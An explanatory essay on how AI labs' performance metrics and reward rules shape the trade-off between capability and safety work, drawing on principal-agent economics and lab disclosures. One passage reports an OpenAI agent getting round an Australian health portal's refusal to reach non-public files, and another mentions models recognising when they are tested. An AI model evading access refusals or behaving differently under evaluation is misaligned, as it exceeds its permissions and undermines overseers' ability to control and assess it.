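# Performance metrics and the trade-off between capability and safety in AI labs

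## What AI labs measure and reward, and what a trade-off between capability and safety means

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their managers ask staff for both capability and safety. Capability is how well an AI system performs tasks, and labs measure it by benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), usage and revenue. Safety is how far a system and its developer avoid serious harm, including misuse, loss of control and security failures. Senior managers at a large company cannot judge every piece of work directly, so labs, like other firms, rely on performance metrics, which are measured quantities used to decide pay, promotion, resources or permission to proceed. Work on capability may crowd out work on safety or support it, depending on which metrics a lab picks and how it combines them.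 Economists and management scholars have studied the general problem for half a century, mostly in workplaces outside AI.

### A month before a release

Suppose a research team has a month left before its lab releases a new model. The team could spend the month on further training that should raise the model's score on a coding benchmark by five points. Or it could look for a rare failure, such as the model bypassing a restriction when it is denied access to a file it needs for a long task. The team has time to do only one of these properly. The head of the lab wants both done but won't be present when the team decides.

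Economists call the head of the lab in this story the principal, the party who wants the work done and gains from it. The team is the agent, the party who chooses how to direct its effort and bears the burden of it. (An "AI agent", by contrast, is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.) Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that when a worker has several duties, incentive pay both makes the worker try harder and steers attention from one duty to another. The multitask problem is that this steering can go wrong if the principal can measure some duties much better than others. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975, described a similar worry. He observed that people find out what their organisation rewards and then do it, or at least pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities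 not rewarded".

Rewards here include much more than bonuses. In part, *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes accounting researchers for reducing Kerr's idea of a reward system to incentive pay. How the team spends its month could have at least four consequences.

Pay is the obvious reward, and in a lab it often includes equity, a stake in the company. Equity works as a metric even without a written formula, because its value moves with the company's valuation. Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new releases drive customer usage and revenue, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. So an employee with shares probably gains sooner and more visibly from work on benchmarks than from searching for failures, although a disaster would also lower the shares' value.

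A researcher can describe a five-point benchmark gain in one line of a promotion case. A month spent looking for flaws in a model and finding none is much harder to write up, and the committee cannot easily tell whether the model was sound or the search was poor.

Researchers at a lab also need computing power and can do little without it. Anthropic acknowledged in the same draft that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people. A team that improves benchmark results may find it easier to get the processors it requests next.

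The last is permission to train or release a model. If a model is never released, a team that improved its benchmark score loses the month it spent on that work. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express article *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

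These rewards combine measures in two basic ways. A lab can give each metric a weight, which is the share of the reward that depends on it. For example, 80% of a bonus might depend on the benchmark score and 20% on a safety score. A good benchmark result can then make up for a bad safety result. Alternatively, the lab can set a gate, a minimum safety standard that the team must meet before the lab pays any reward or releases the product. A good benchmark result can't make up for missing this standard, but the team gains nothing by exceeding it. Both methods require the lab to measure safety, and measuring it is most of the difficulty.

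### Why safety is harder to measure

If a team tests its model on 1,000 questions and the benchmark score rises from 70% to 75%, the change is about two and a half times the statistical error of the comparison, so it is unlikely to be luck. If the team had instead halved the rate of a dangerous failure, from two in a million queries to one in a million, tests of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures either before or after the work (the chance is 99.7%). The team would therefore be unable to tell from these results whether it had reduced the failure rate at all.

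At the scale of real use, the two teams have done very different things. Each day, users of a widely deployed model send it billions of queries, while test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, noted. If every query carries the same small chance *p* of a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries is

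1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

which is tiny for a thousand queries and practically certain for a billion. On a billion queries a day, halving the rate in this example prevents about a thousand failures daily. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million queries without a single failure. That is feasible for short answers, less so if each trial is a task lasting hours. The sum also assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones.

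Researchers are developing more efficient ways to estimate how often rare failures occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, where plain repeated sampling takes too much computing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) concentrate their samples on the partial answers that look most likely to end in the failure. Such methods could narrow the gap in measurement, but someone must first specify which failure to look for. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), events never seen during development are likely to become prominent once the public has the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, a possibility that Anthropic's draft prospectus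 called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as the Hindustan Times reported in *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

Incident counts are less reliable when incidents are discovered late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the portal had refused the agent's request, and the agent found a way round the refusal while OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and spending. OpenAI became aware of the breach only in August, so a manager who scored its teams on known incidents at the end of June would have missed this one. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, and the prime minister wanted to know why the government's own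 systems had also missed the breach, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Officials do not believe that the agent reached anyone's personal medical information.

It is also unclear whose score the breach should have lowered. The fault might lie with the people who designed the training task, those who set limits on the agent's access to the internet, or those who should have been reading the logs. A lab can usually work out how much one team contributed to a benchmark gain by rerunning the test with and without that team's change, but it can hardly rerun a breach in the same way.

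The results that labs publish show the same imbalance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, compared what developers publish about leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on a shared set of capability benchmarks. The equivalent table for safety and related qualities was mostly empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks listed. Stanford HAI stressed that the labs do test for safety internally, but they rarely publish the results in a form that allows comparison. Customers and investors can therefore easily rank models by capability but have no comparable way to rank them by safety, which weakens the pressure on labs to reward safety.

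### Counting harms or counting precautions

Chemical plants faced the problem of measuring safety long before AI labs did. The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators for Public Authorities and Communities/Public* (2008) calls safety "difficult to measure directly" and distinguishes two kinds of indirect measure. Outcome measures, such as the number of accidents, record whether harm occurred or became less likely. Other writers call these "lagging" indicators. Activity measures record whether an organisation is carrying out the actions it believes necessary to lower the risk, such as inspections or drills. These are usually called "leading" indicators.

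For the team with a month to spend, an outcome measure would be the number of times the model evades a restriction in the year after release. An activity measure would be the number of test scenarios the team ran before release.

Outcome measures count what people care about, but they arrive late and, as the OECD noted, do not explain why a result came about. Public counts of AI incidents have further problems. Stanford HAI counted 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors check each entry, and their coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. An automated monitor run by the OECD has broader coverage and found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Neither count is a rate, so both could rise because more people used AI, with no change in how safe any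 one system is.

An activity measure solves the problems of delay and attribution, because the manager can count the scenarios on the day of release and knows who ran them. But the manager can't be sure that the count has much to do with harm. A hundred scenarios that the model was bound to pass count as much as a hundred that might have caught something, and a team under pressure will notice that the easy ones are quicker to write. Improving a metric without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming. Vague categories make gaming easier. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, observed that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research. If a lab rewarded hours of "safety work", much ordinary work could probably qualify.

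### Three meanings of "trade-off"

People who argue about whether capability and safety trade off are often answering different questions. Two activities are complements if doing more of one makes the other cheaper, more productive or more valuable, and substitutes if it does the opposite. Capability and safety can be either, and which they are may depend on whether the question is about the model, the worker or the lab's income.

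One technical question is whether making a model safer makes it better or worse at its tasks. Researchers call the capability, time or money lost by making a model safer the "alignment tax". The best-known case where a safety technique seemed to improve capability instead is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Delaney and colleagues recalled that it began as a safety technique and also made models more likely to respond helpfully to users. Capability can also affect safety, for better or worse. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, but that more powerful AI is more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways.

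A different question is whether an hour spent on one task makes an hour on the other harder for the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the example of schoolteachers, who have to teach both basic skills, which standard tests capture, and higher-order thinking, which they capture badly. If drilling for the test leaves a teacher with less time and energy for discussion, the two tasks are substitutes in terms of effort, and a bonus for test scores will draw effort away from thinking skills. This shift towards the better-rewarded task is called effort substitution. If preparing the drills also makes it easier to prepare the discussions, the tasks are complements. The research team's two jobs similarly compete for the same four weeks, unless work on one also helps with the other. For example, a tool that the team builds for reading the model's coding attempts might also show when the model got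 round a refusal.

The third question is whether capability is worth more to the lab when safety is high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that business customers want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an obvious interest in this being true, but the logic is easy to follow. A bank might pay a great deal for a model that can run its payments, and nothing for an equally capable one that sometimes evades access controls. For that customer, capability and safety are complements. They would be substitutes in value if a reputation for safety won the contract by itself, so that higher benchmark scores added little.

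A single piece of work can involve a trade-off in one sense but not in another. A new safety technique might improve the model's answers and please customers, but take a week that the team would otherwise have spent on the benchmark. There is then a trade-off in how the team spends its time, but not in the model's performance or its appeal to customers.

Reward rules mainly affect how a team divides its effort and how much it values each result. A bonus formula changes how the team divides its working hours. If a lab gives the search for failures to a separate team, the two tasks no longer compete for the same people's hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that a principal can also encourage a poorly measured task by restricting competing tasks or paying less for them. Under a gate, the team receives no reward for its five points unless the model passes the safety tests. This makes the two results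 complements in the team's reward, even if customers don't value them that way. Reward rules leave the technical relation largely unchanged. They don't alter how a given training method affects a model's accuracy, though over some years well-rewarded researchers might find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A finding about one sense of "trade-off" does not carry over to the others. Measurements of AI models bear on the technical question, but they don't show how a team would choose to spend its time. Economic theory deals with effort and value, and its conclusions depend on workers and measurements being as the model assumes. Controlled experiments can establish that a change in rewards caused a change in behaviour, though usually over short tasks and small sums. Evidence from hospitals and job centres that came under new targets involves real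 careers and real harm, but the work is quite unlike research.

Statistical studies of companies cover many firms over many years, but firms that include safety in their pay formulas may already differ from those that do not. Case histories let a reader follow events inside a single company in order, but writers tend to pick companies where something went wrong. Evidence from the labs themselves is the most direct but also the scarcest, since it consists largely of what the companies chose to disclose and what reporters and former employees have added.

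## The economic model of rewarding one worker for two tasks

A bonus for benchmark points alone will probably lead a research team to spend less effort looking for failures. The size of this shift is less obvious, as is the size of the safety reward needed to reverse it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper gives a way to work out both from what each task pays, how well the employer can measure it, and how much harder work on one task makes the other.

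### Two efforts and two reward rates

Their model allows any number of tasks and many kinds of cost, but two tasks and a simple cost are enough to show the effect. Let *t*₁ be the team's effort on capability and *t*₂ its effort on safety, each measured relative to the level the team would choose on a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people enjoy work up to a point and need incentives only to go beyond it, so the team does some work on both tasks even on a flat salary. At *t*₂ = 0 the team does as much safety work as it would on a flat salary, and a negative *t*₂ means it does less.

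Moving away from that level has a cost for the team, in tiredness or in lost time for things it would rather do:

cost = ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + *k*·*t*₁·*t*₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the one before. The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. The tasks are substitutes in effort if *k* is positive and complements if it is negative.

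Now let the lab pay *b*₁ for each unit of capability effort and *b*₂ for each unit of safety effort, and suppose for the moment that it can measure both perfectly. The team adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

*b*₁ = *t*₁ + *k*·*t*₂

*b*₂ = *t*₂ + *k*·*t*₁

Subtracting *k* times the second equation from the first removes *t*₂ and gives the first result below. The second result follows in the same way.

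*t*₁ = (*b*₁ − *k*·*b*₂) / (1 − *k*²)

*t*₂ = (*b*₂ − *k*·*b*₁) / (1 − *k*²)

The capability reward *b*₁ appears in the formula for safety effort with a minus sign. When *k* is positive, a lab that raises its capability reward therefore lowers safety effort even if it leaves the safety reward unchanged, an effect called effort substitution.

| *k* | Capability reward *b*₁ | Safety reward *b*₂ | Capability effort *t*₁ | Safety effort *t*₂ |
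|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the tasks are substitutes and only capability work is rewarded. The team does 0.67 units less safety work than it would with no bonus scheme, assuming it was doing at least that much to begin with. If the lab then adds a safety reward half as large as the capability reward, safety effort only returns to where it started, and the lab is paying a bonus for work it used to get without one. To get a substantial increase, the lab has to raise the safety reward to 0.8, and capability effort is then 40% lower than in the top row.

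The break-even point is *b*₂ = *k*·*b*₁. With *k* = 0.5, more than a third of the total reward has to depend on safety for the scheme to increase safety effort. A bonus that is 80% capability and 20% safety leaves safety effort at −0.27. So an outsider who learns that a fifth of the bonuses at some lab depend on safety can't tell whether the bonuses help safety or harm it, because the small safety weight may offset only part of the harm done by the capability weight.

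The problem disappears when *k* = −0.5. Safety effort rises by 0.67 even though the lab pays nothing for it, because capability work makes safety work easier.

### When the lab can't measure safety

So far the lab could always fix the problem by raising *b*₂. Suppose instead that it can't measure safety at all. Then *b*₂ has to be zero, and the lab can adjust only the capability reward.

Suppose also that the capability measure is noisy. A bonus based on a noisy score makes part of the team's pay a matter of luck, and people who dislike risk want a higher salary to accept that. In the model this extra cost is ½·*r*·σ₁²·*b*₁², where *r* is the strength of the team's dislike of risk and σ₁² is the variance of the error in the capability measure. The lab's best choice is the *b*₁ that maximises the value of the work minus the team's cost of effort and this cost of risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom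 showed that it is

*b*₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of capability effort and one more unit of safety effort are worth to the lab. C₁₁ is the rate at which extra capability effort becomes more costly as the team does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same for safety. C₁₂ is the amount by which a unit of one task raises the cost of an extra unit of the other. For the simple cost function above, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is *k*, so the formula shrinks to

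*b*₁ = (B₁ − *k*·B₂) / (1 + *r*σ₁²·(1 − *k*²))

The numerator is the value of capability work minus the value of the safety work it displaces, and the denominator allows for risk. If both kinds of work are equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1) and *r*σ₁² = 1, the best capability reward is 0.29 when the tasks compete (*k* = 0.5), 0.50 when they neither compete nor help each other (*k* = 0), and 0.86 when they help each other (*k* = −0.5). The best reward is three times as high in the last case as in the first, even though the benchmark is equally noisy and a point on it is worth the same.

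This argument for weak incentives holds even if the benchmark measures capability well. With no noise and *k* = 0.5, the best reward is still only 0.5. If safety work is twice as valuable as capability work, the best reward is zero, however precise the benchmark. If safety work is three times as valuable, the formula gives a negative number, which would mean paying the team to score lower. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that workers who can freely spoil their own results would then do so, so the best reward is again zero.

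Even at the best reward of 0.29, the team does 0.19 units less safety work than it would with no bonus. The lab accepts this loss because it values the capability gain more. But B₂ is the value of safety to the lab, so it includes harm to other people only as far as the lab expects to pay for it, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. The reward that is best for the lab may therefore be too high for everyone else.

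Holmstrom and Milgrom also noted that the formula directly includes interactions between the tasks in the worker's costs, but not in the value of the results. This matters for the argument that customers want models that are both capable and controllable. If they do, safety work is more valuable, which raises B₂. But when the tasks compete for effort and the lab can't measure safety, a higher B₂ *lowers* the best capability reward. Commercial demand for safety is then a reason to pay less for benchmark scores.

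### When a flat salary is best

The argument is strongest when both tasks compete for the same hours and the worker doesn't mind how those hours are divided. If only one task earns a bonus, the worker then spends all of the hours on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. On a fixed wage, the worker is still willing to work some hours and has no reason to resist instructions about how to divide them.

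Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the example of a contractor who remodels houses. Delays are common and annoying, but home contracts rarely reward finishing on time. According to the model, this is because homeowners can't easily measure care, courtesy or good advice, and a contractor with a bonus for speed would skimp on them. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often do reward finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline.

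They found a similar pattern in fast food. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of what they sold, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. They argue that an owner can safely have strong sales incentives because the owner also loses out if the restaurant runs down. A salaried manager with the same incentives might neglect the building and the customers' goodwill. These comparisons fit the model, but they don't rule out other reasons for the difference in pay.

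The research team with a month left before a release has something close to a single pool of hours. If its lab can't measure the search for failures, then under the model the lab should pay a salary and tell the team how to split the month. Shares in the company complicate this because they make staff partial owners. By the franchise argument, a strong capability bonus should be less dangerous when staff would also lose money in a disaster, but this holds only for disasters that reduce the share price while they still own the shares.

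### How much rests on the assumptions

The model assumes linear rewards, so each extra unit of measured performance earns the same amount. Holmstrom and Milgrom had earlier shown that linear rewards are best if workers continuously adjust their effort as they watch their results accumulate. They thought this suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in jobs where results build up through steady effort. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) defends linear contracts on different grounds. A manager who can make results more or less variable can exploit any reward that isn't linear. For example, a team just short of a promotion threshold gains from gambling on a risky training run.

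Rewards in AI labs are often far from linear. A promotion is a step, shares pay out over years, and a rare disaster does not build up steadily the way sales commission does. The figure of 0.29 is therefore not advice about real bonuses. But the effect has the same direction whenever the reward makes extra capability work more attractive and doing that work makes safety work harder.

Many people who work on AI safety presumably do so because they care about it. In the model, this motivation raises their starting level of safety work but doesn't make the cut smaller when only capability is rewarded. With *k* = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for capability alone, a committed team and an indifferent one both cut their safety work by 0.67 units, provided that each was doing at least that much. The committed team still does more safety work than the indifferent one. The model also treats the team's preferences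 as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that being paid for benchmark scores gradually changes what people care about.

The outcome then depends on *k*, which nobody appears to have measured inside a lab. Its sign is uncertain. It could well be positive for a team with four weeks left and negative for the same team over a year, if tools the team builds for one task are useful for the other. It may also differ between teams. To estimate it, a lab would have to change the capability reward for some teams and observe how their safety effort changed, but the lab has trouble measuring safety effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed in much of their paper that the tasks were perfect substitutes, and they listed this as a caveat because it excludes complements.

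### Hiring someone who cares more about safety

*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about strong rewards. In its model, a manager divides a fixed resource, such as a budget, between two goals. The paper calls the better-measured goal "profits" and the worse-measured one "impact", but the model is meant to apply more widely. The manager knows things the board doesn't about how productive each use of the money would be. Strong rewards make the manager act on that knowledge, so the board loses something by weakening them.

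Suppose the manager would personally like to give a share α of the budget to profits, and that *c* measures how much the manager dislikes departing from that share. With reward rates *b*₁ for profits and *b*₂ for impact, it follows from their set-up that profits receive on average

α + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*c*

With *b*₁ = 0.8, *b*₂ = 0.2 and *c* = 2, the rewards push an extra 30% of the budget towards profits. A board that wants an even split can lower *b*₁, but then the manager makes less use of what he or she knows. It can raise *b*₂, but then the manager chases whatever the poor measure of impact counts. Or it can appoint someone who would personally give profits only 20%, so that the rewards bring the average to 50%.

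In a lab, this would mean paying the head of research well for capability and choosing someone who cares more about safety than the board does. Chaigneau and colleagues contrast their result with a 2016 model by the economists Bénabou and Tirole, in which workers differ in intrinsic motivation and employers can't observe it. In that model, the workers who care most about impact choose weaker profit incentives, because strong ones would draw them away from what they value.

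The hiring solution only works if the board can recognise such a person. Candidates know what boards want, and Chaigneau and colleagues show that under some conditions candidates will exaggerate their convictions through sacrifices such as donations and volunteering. A manager whose bias is too strong also destroys value by spending far too much on the favoured goal. The model also concerns one person dividing a budget, so it is less useful for understanding a team of researchers who are short of time.

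Chaigneau and Sahuguet's theory makes pay packages harder to interpret. A company that professes a mission but pays its executives almost entirely for financial results looks hypocritical, and they cite a critic who called weak environmental and social incentives "window dressing". Under their theory, though, the company could be sincere if its executives already care so much about the mission that they need financial incentives to balance it. The contract would look the same either way, so to tell which is true, one would have to see what the executives do with money when the two goals conflict.

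Chaigneau and Sahuguet also predict that when a firm gets better at measuring a goal, its culture will shift away from that goal, because the firm can now pay for results and has less need of people who believe in the goal. Better safety tests might therefore lead a lab to hire fewer people with strong views about safety. If the tests were worse than the lab thought, it would have fewer such people to guard against their flaws.

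### Do misaligned measures call for weak rewards?

Often a lab has a single score that reflects both tasks, but in the wrong proportions. Economists usually predict that the reward for a score should be weaker the less the score matches what the employer wants, an idea that goes back to a 1992 paper by George Baker. In a simple version, the best reward rate is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between two arrows. One arrow shows how much each task adds to the score, and the other shows how much each task adds to what the employer values. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the employer should not base rewards on the score.

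Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, showed that the best measure leans towards tasks the worker finds easy, so a measure can't be judged only by how well it matches the employer's priorities. Any reward tied to a score exposes the worker to the noise in it, and a score that leans towards the easier task gets more work done for the same exposure. The working-paper version (2008) gives the exact condition. A perfectly aligned measure beats an equally responsive misaligned one only if all tasks are equally difficult and have no effect on each other, which in the two-task model means equal costs and *k* = 0. So a lab whose composite score gives safety less weight than its managers privately do isn't necessarily designing its incentives badly. However, the result covers only the joint gain of employer and worker, and leaves out any harm a neglected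 safety problem might do to others.

*Multitasking and performance measurement* (Nannerup and Olsen, 2014) reverses the prediction in some settings. In its model, the employer can reward effort on one particular activity directly, as well as the measured outcome. The employer then uses the outcome measure *more* when the worker has several tasks, and also when the worker has private knowledge, even if the measure is poorly correlated with the real outcome.

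*Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2025) reports an experiment on the usual prediction. Eighty-eight students played the worker, choosing effort levels for two activities over 32 rounds, while a computer played the employer. The angle between score and quality was about 17 degrees for one group and about 71 degrees for the other, for which the cosine rule recommends a piece rate roughly a third as high. Each student worked half the rounds at the rate recommended for their own group and half at the other group's rate.

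As the theory predicted, strong rewards with the badly misaligned score made students work harder and reduced the employer's profit. But weak rewards with the well-aligned score cost the employer less than predicted, because students kept working harder than the pay justified. Nuño-Ledesma suggests that this may help explain why weak incentives are so common. If so, their prevalence is poor evidence that employers have understood the multitask problem, since some may be using weak incentives by mistake and losing little money. An on-screen calculator showed students the cost of every choice, so the experiment tests how people respond to a known *k* and can't be used to estimate a lab's own *k*.

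## Weighted scores, minimum standards and separate teams

Even if capability and safety work compete for the same hours, a lab can choose how the two results combine in a team's pay. Under some formulas, such as one that rewards capability only if safety meets a minimum standard, doing better on one task can increase the reward for doing better on the other. The lab can also give the tasks to different people.

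### Three formulas for the same ten hours

Suppose a team has 10 hours to divide between capability and safety, with *c* hours going to capability and *s* hours to safety. Each hour produces one unit of measured output, and the team wants the largest possible reward.

Under a weighted sum, the reward is 0.7*c* + 0.3*s*. Moving an hour from safety to capability lowers the reward by 0.3 and raises it by 0.7, however many hours the team has already moved, so the team spends all 10 hours on capability. Weights of 51% and 49% would have the same effect. If each extra hour on a task produced less than the one before, the team would do some of both, but not in proportion to the weights. For example, if output on each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, a team with 70/30 weights would spend about 8.4 hours on capability and 1.6 on safety.

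If the reward is a product, *c*^0.7 · *s*^0.3, it is zero when either task gets no time. The team now spends 7 hours on capability and 3 on safety. An extra hour of safety work is worth 0.3·(*c*/*s*)^0.7, which increases with the amount of capability work the team has done.

Under a gate at *s* = 4, the team's reward is *c* if it has produced at least 4 units of safety, and zero otherwise. The team spends 4 hours on safety and 6 on capability. A fifth hour of safety work would reduce its reward by one unit.

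The discussion so far has assumed that the safety measure is accurate. Suppose instead that the team gets credit for writing easy tests, and that an hour spent writing them counts as much as three hours of real searching.

| Rule | Capability hours, honest measure | Safety hours, honest measure | Capability hours, easy tests | Hours writing easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
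| Product | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gate at 4 | 6 | 4 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

When easy tests are available, the team does no real searching under any of the rules. The weighted sum gives the most extreme result, because an hour of easy tests now adds 0.9 to the score and an hour of capability work adds only 0.7. Under the gate, the team meets the standard in 80 minutes and spends the rest of its time on capability.

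A less obvious weakness of the product is that it depends on where the safety scale starts. If every team gets 5 units of safety credit before doing anything, the reward becomes *c*^0.7 · (*s* + 5)^0.3 and each team goes back to spending all 10 hours on capability. A safety score out of 100 would cause this problem if a careless team still got 50. The product also lets one unlucky safety result wipe out the reward for good capability work.

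A gate has different effects when the safety test is noisy. If the error in the test has a standard deviation of one unit, a team that spends exactly the minimum 4 hours on safety fails half the time. The team therefore does best on average by spending more than the minimum, about 5.2 hours, which lowers its failure rate to about 12%. If the standard deviation is ten units, the result is mostly luck, and the team does best by spending only about half an hour on safety.

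Retries also weaken a gate. With the smaller error, a team that has done only 3 hours of safety work has a 16% chance of passing a single test, but an 82% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. People near a threshold may also adjust the figures. Chinese officials who had to keep accidental deaths below an annual ceiling reported totals that clustered suspiciously just under it.

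### Paying for success at both tasks

MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, worked out the best pay scheme for a worker who would rather concentrate on one task when the employer needs both. They concluded that the scheme has to make the worker see the tasks as complements, and that only success at both should earn a large reward. Pay typically doesn't rise steadily with success. When each task can only succeed or fail, a worker who succeeds at one may earn less than a worker who succeeds at neither, because a lone success is a sign that the worker neglected the other task.

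Suppose a researcher who concentrates on one task succeeds at it 90% of the time and at the other task 10% of the time. A researcher who divides the time evenly succeeds at each 50% of the time. If every success pays 1, both researchers earn 1 on average, so they may as well do the work they like. Now suppose the lab pays 4 for success at both tasks and nothing otherwise. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the other, dividing the time still earns 1 on average, but concentrating earns only 0.36.

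The researcher who does what the lab wants now gets nothing three times out of four. People who dislike risk would want a higher salary to accept this, and some would look for another job.

### Scores that are wrong and scores that are noisy

All these schemes need scores, and a score can be bad in two ways. It can give the tasks the wrong relative importance, or it can be noisy. Feltham and Xie, in a 1994 accounting paper, and George Baker, in a 2002 paper on distortion and risk, analysed both defects together. The cos θ rule for misaligned scores ignores noise. For two tasks that don't interact, the fuller version is

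*b* = |*v*|·|*g*|·cos θ / (|*g*|² + *r*σ²)

where |*v*| is the length of the arrow for what the employer values, |*g*| is the length of the arrow for what the score counts, and *r*σ² is the worker's dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the score's error.

Suppose a unit of capability work and a unit of safety work are each worth 1. The lab can use a perfectly precise benchmark that ignores safety, or a panel of experts who give both tasks equal credit but mark erratically. The benchmark produces a joint gain for lab and team of 0.5, half of what perfect measurement of both tasks would allow. The panel produces 2/(2 + *r*σ²), so even a fairly erratic panel produces a larger gain than the benchmark as long as *r*σ² is below 2.

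The lab could also keep the benchmark and add a separate, noisy safety score. This always helps a little if the tasks don't interact, but the best reward on the safety score is only 1/(1 + *r*σ²), which is a tenth of the reward on the benchmark when *r*σ² = 9. A small safety weight might therefore be a sensible response to a noisy measure rather than a token gesture. But if the tasks compete for effort with *k* = 0.5, the team would do less safety work with such a small reward than on a flat salary.

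### Keeping the weights uncertain

A team can exploit a formula more easily if it knows the weights. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued for not telling candidates which topics a civil service examination would cover, so that they would study all of them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, worked out when this kind of secrecy is worthwhile.

In a model by Ederer and colleagues, a worker finds one of two tasks easier, and only the worker knows which. The employer wants a balance of both. If a worker finds safety 20% harder, the employer would have to pay 20% more for safety than for the other task to get balanced work. But the employer can't tell who needs that contract, and a worker who finds safety easier would take it and do only safety work. They proved that no menu of linear contracts with known terms gets both kinds of worker to do both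 tasks, even if their preferences are slight.

Their alternative is for the employer to toss a coin and keep the result secret until the work is done. If it lands heads, capability earns the higher rate, and if tails, safety does. A worker who dislikes risk will do some of both as insurance. Suppose the winning task earns 1 per unit and the other earns nothing, one task is 20% more burdensome than the other, and *r* = 3. By their formulas, the worker puts 0.24 units of effort into the less burdensome task and 0.18 into the other. If the rewards were instead equal and known in advance, and set so that the worker bore the same total burden, the worker would put 0.45 units into the less burdensome task and none into the other.

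Slight uncertainty about the weights may not lead a team to balance its effort. The lower possible weight on a task has to be less than 1/λ of the higher one, where λ is how many times more burdensome the team finds the task it dislikes. A lab that tossed a coin to choose between 55/45 and 45/55 weights would not get balanced effort from a team that found safety work 50% more burdensome than capability work.

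The coin toss also makes pay riskier, so the employer has to pay more overall. Ederer and colleagues showed that a known contract is better if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks, or if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers. That last condition probably matters most in a lab. If managers know that a team would rather work on capability, they can pay more for safety and publish the rate. The model also assumes that the employer can't use complicated formulas or give the two tasks to different people.

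### One team or two

Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak rewards. A lab that assigns three of its ten researchers to safety on a flat salary gets the same 7:3 split as the product formula, without needing a safety score. It can then make the capability bonus as strong as it likes, because the researchers who receive it have no safety hours to cut.

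The lab still can't tell whether the three are searching well for problems. The other seven, who know the model best, lose their reason to report problems or build tools for finding them.

Theorists disagree about whether splitting the work is usually better. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2014) compares assigning two tasks to separate workers with assigning both to one worker, when the employer can pay only on a single combined measure of performance. The employer can get any combination of efforts from separate workers but only some combinations from one worker, though it pays less for those. In Balmaceda's model, the employer prefers one worker except when the tasks are complements and success is worth too little to justify high effort on both. This is evidence against separate teams only where a lab has no separate score for each task.

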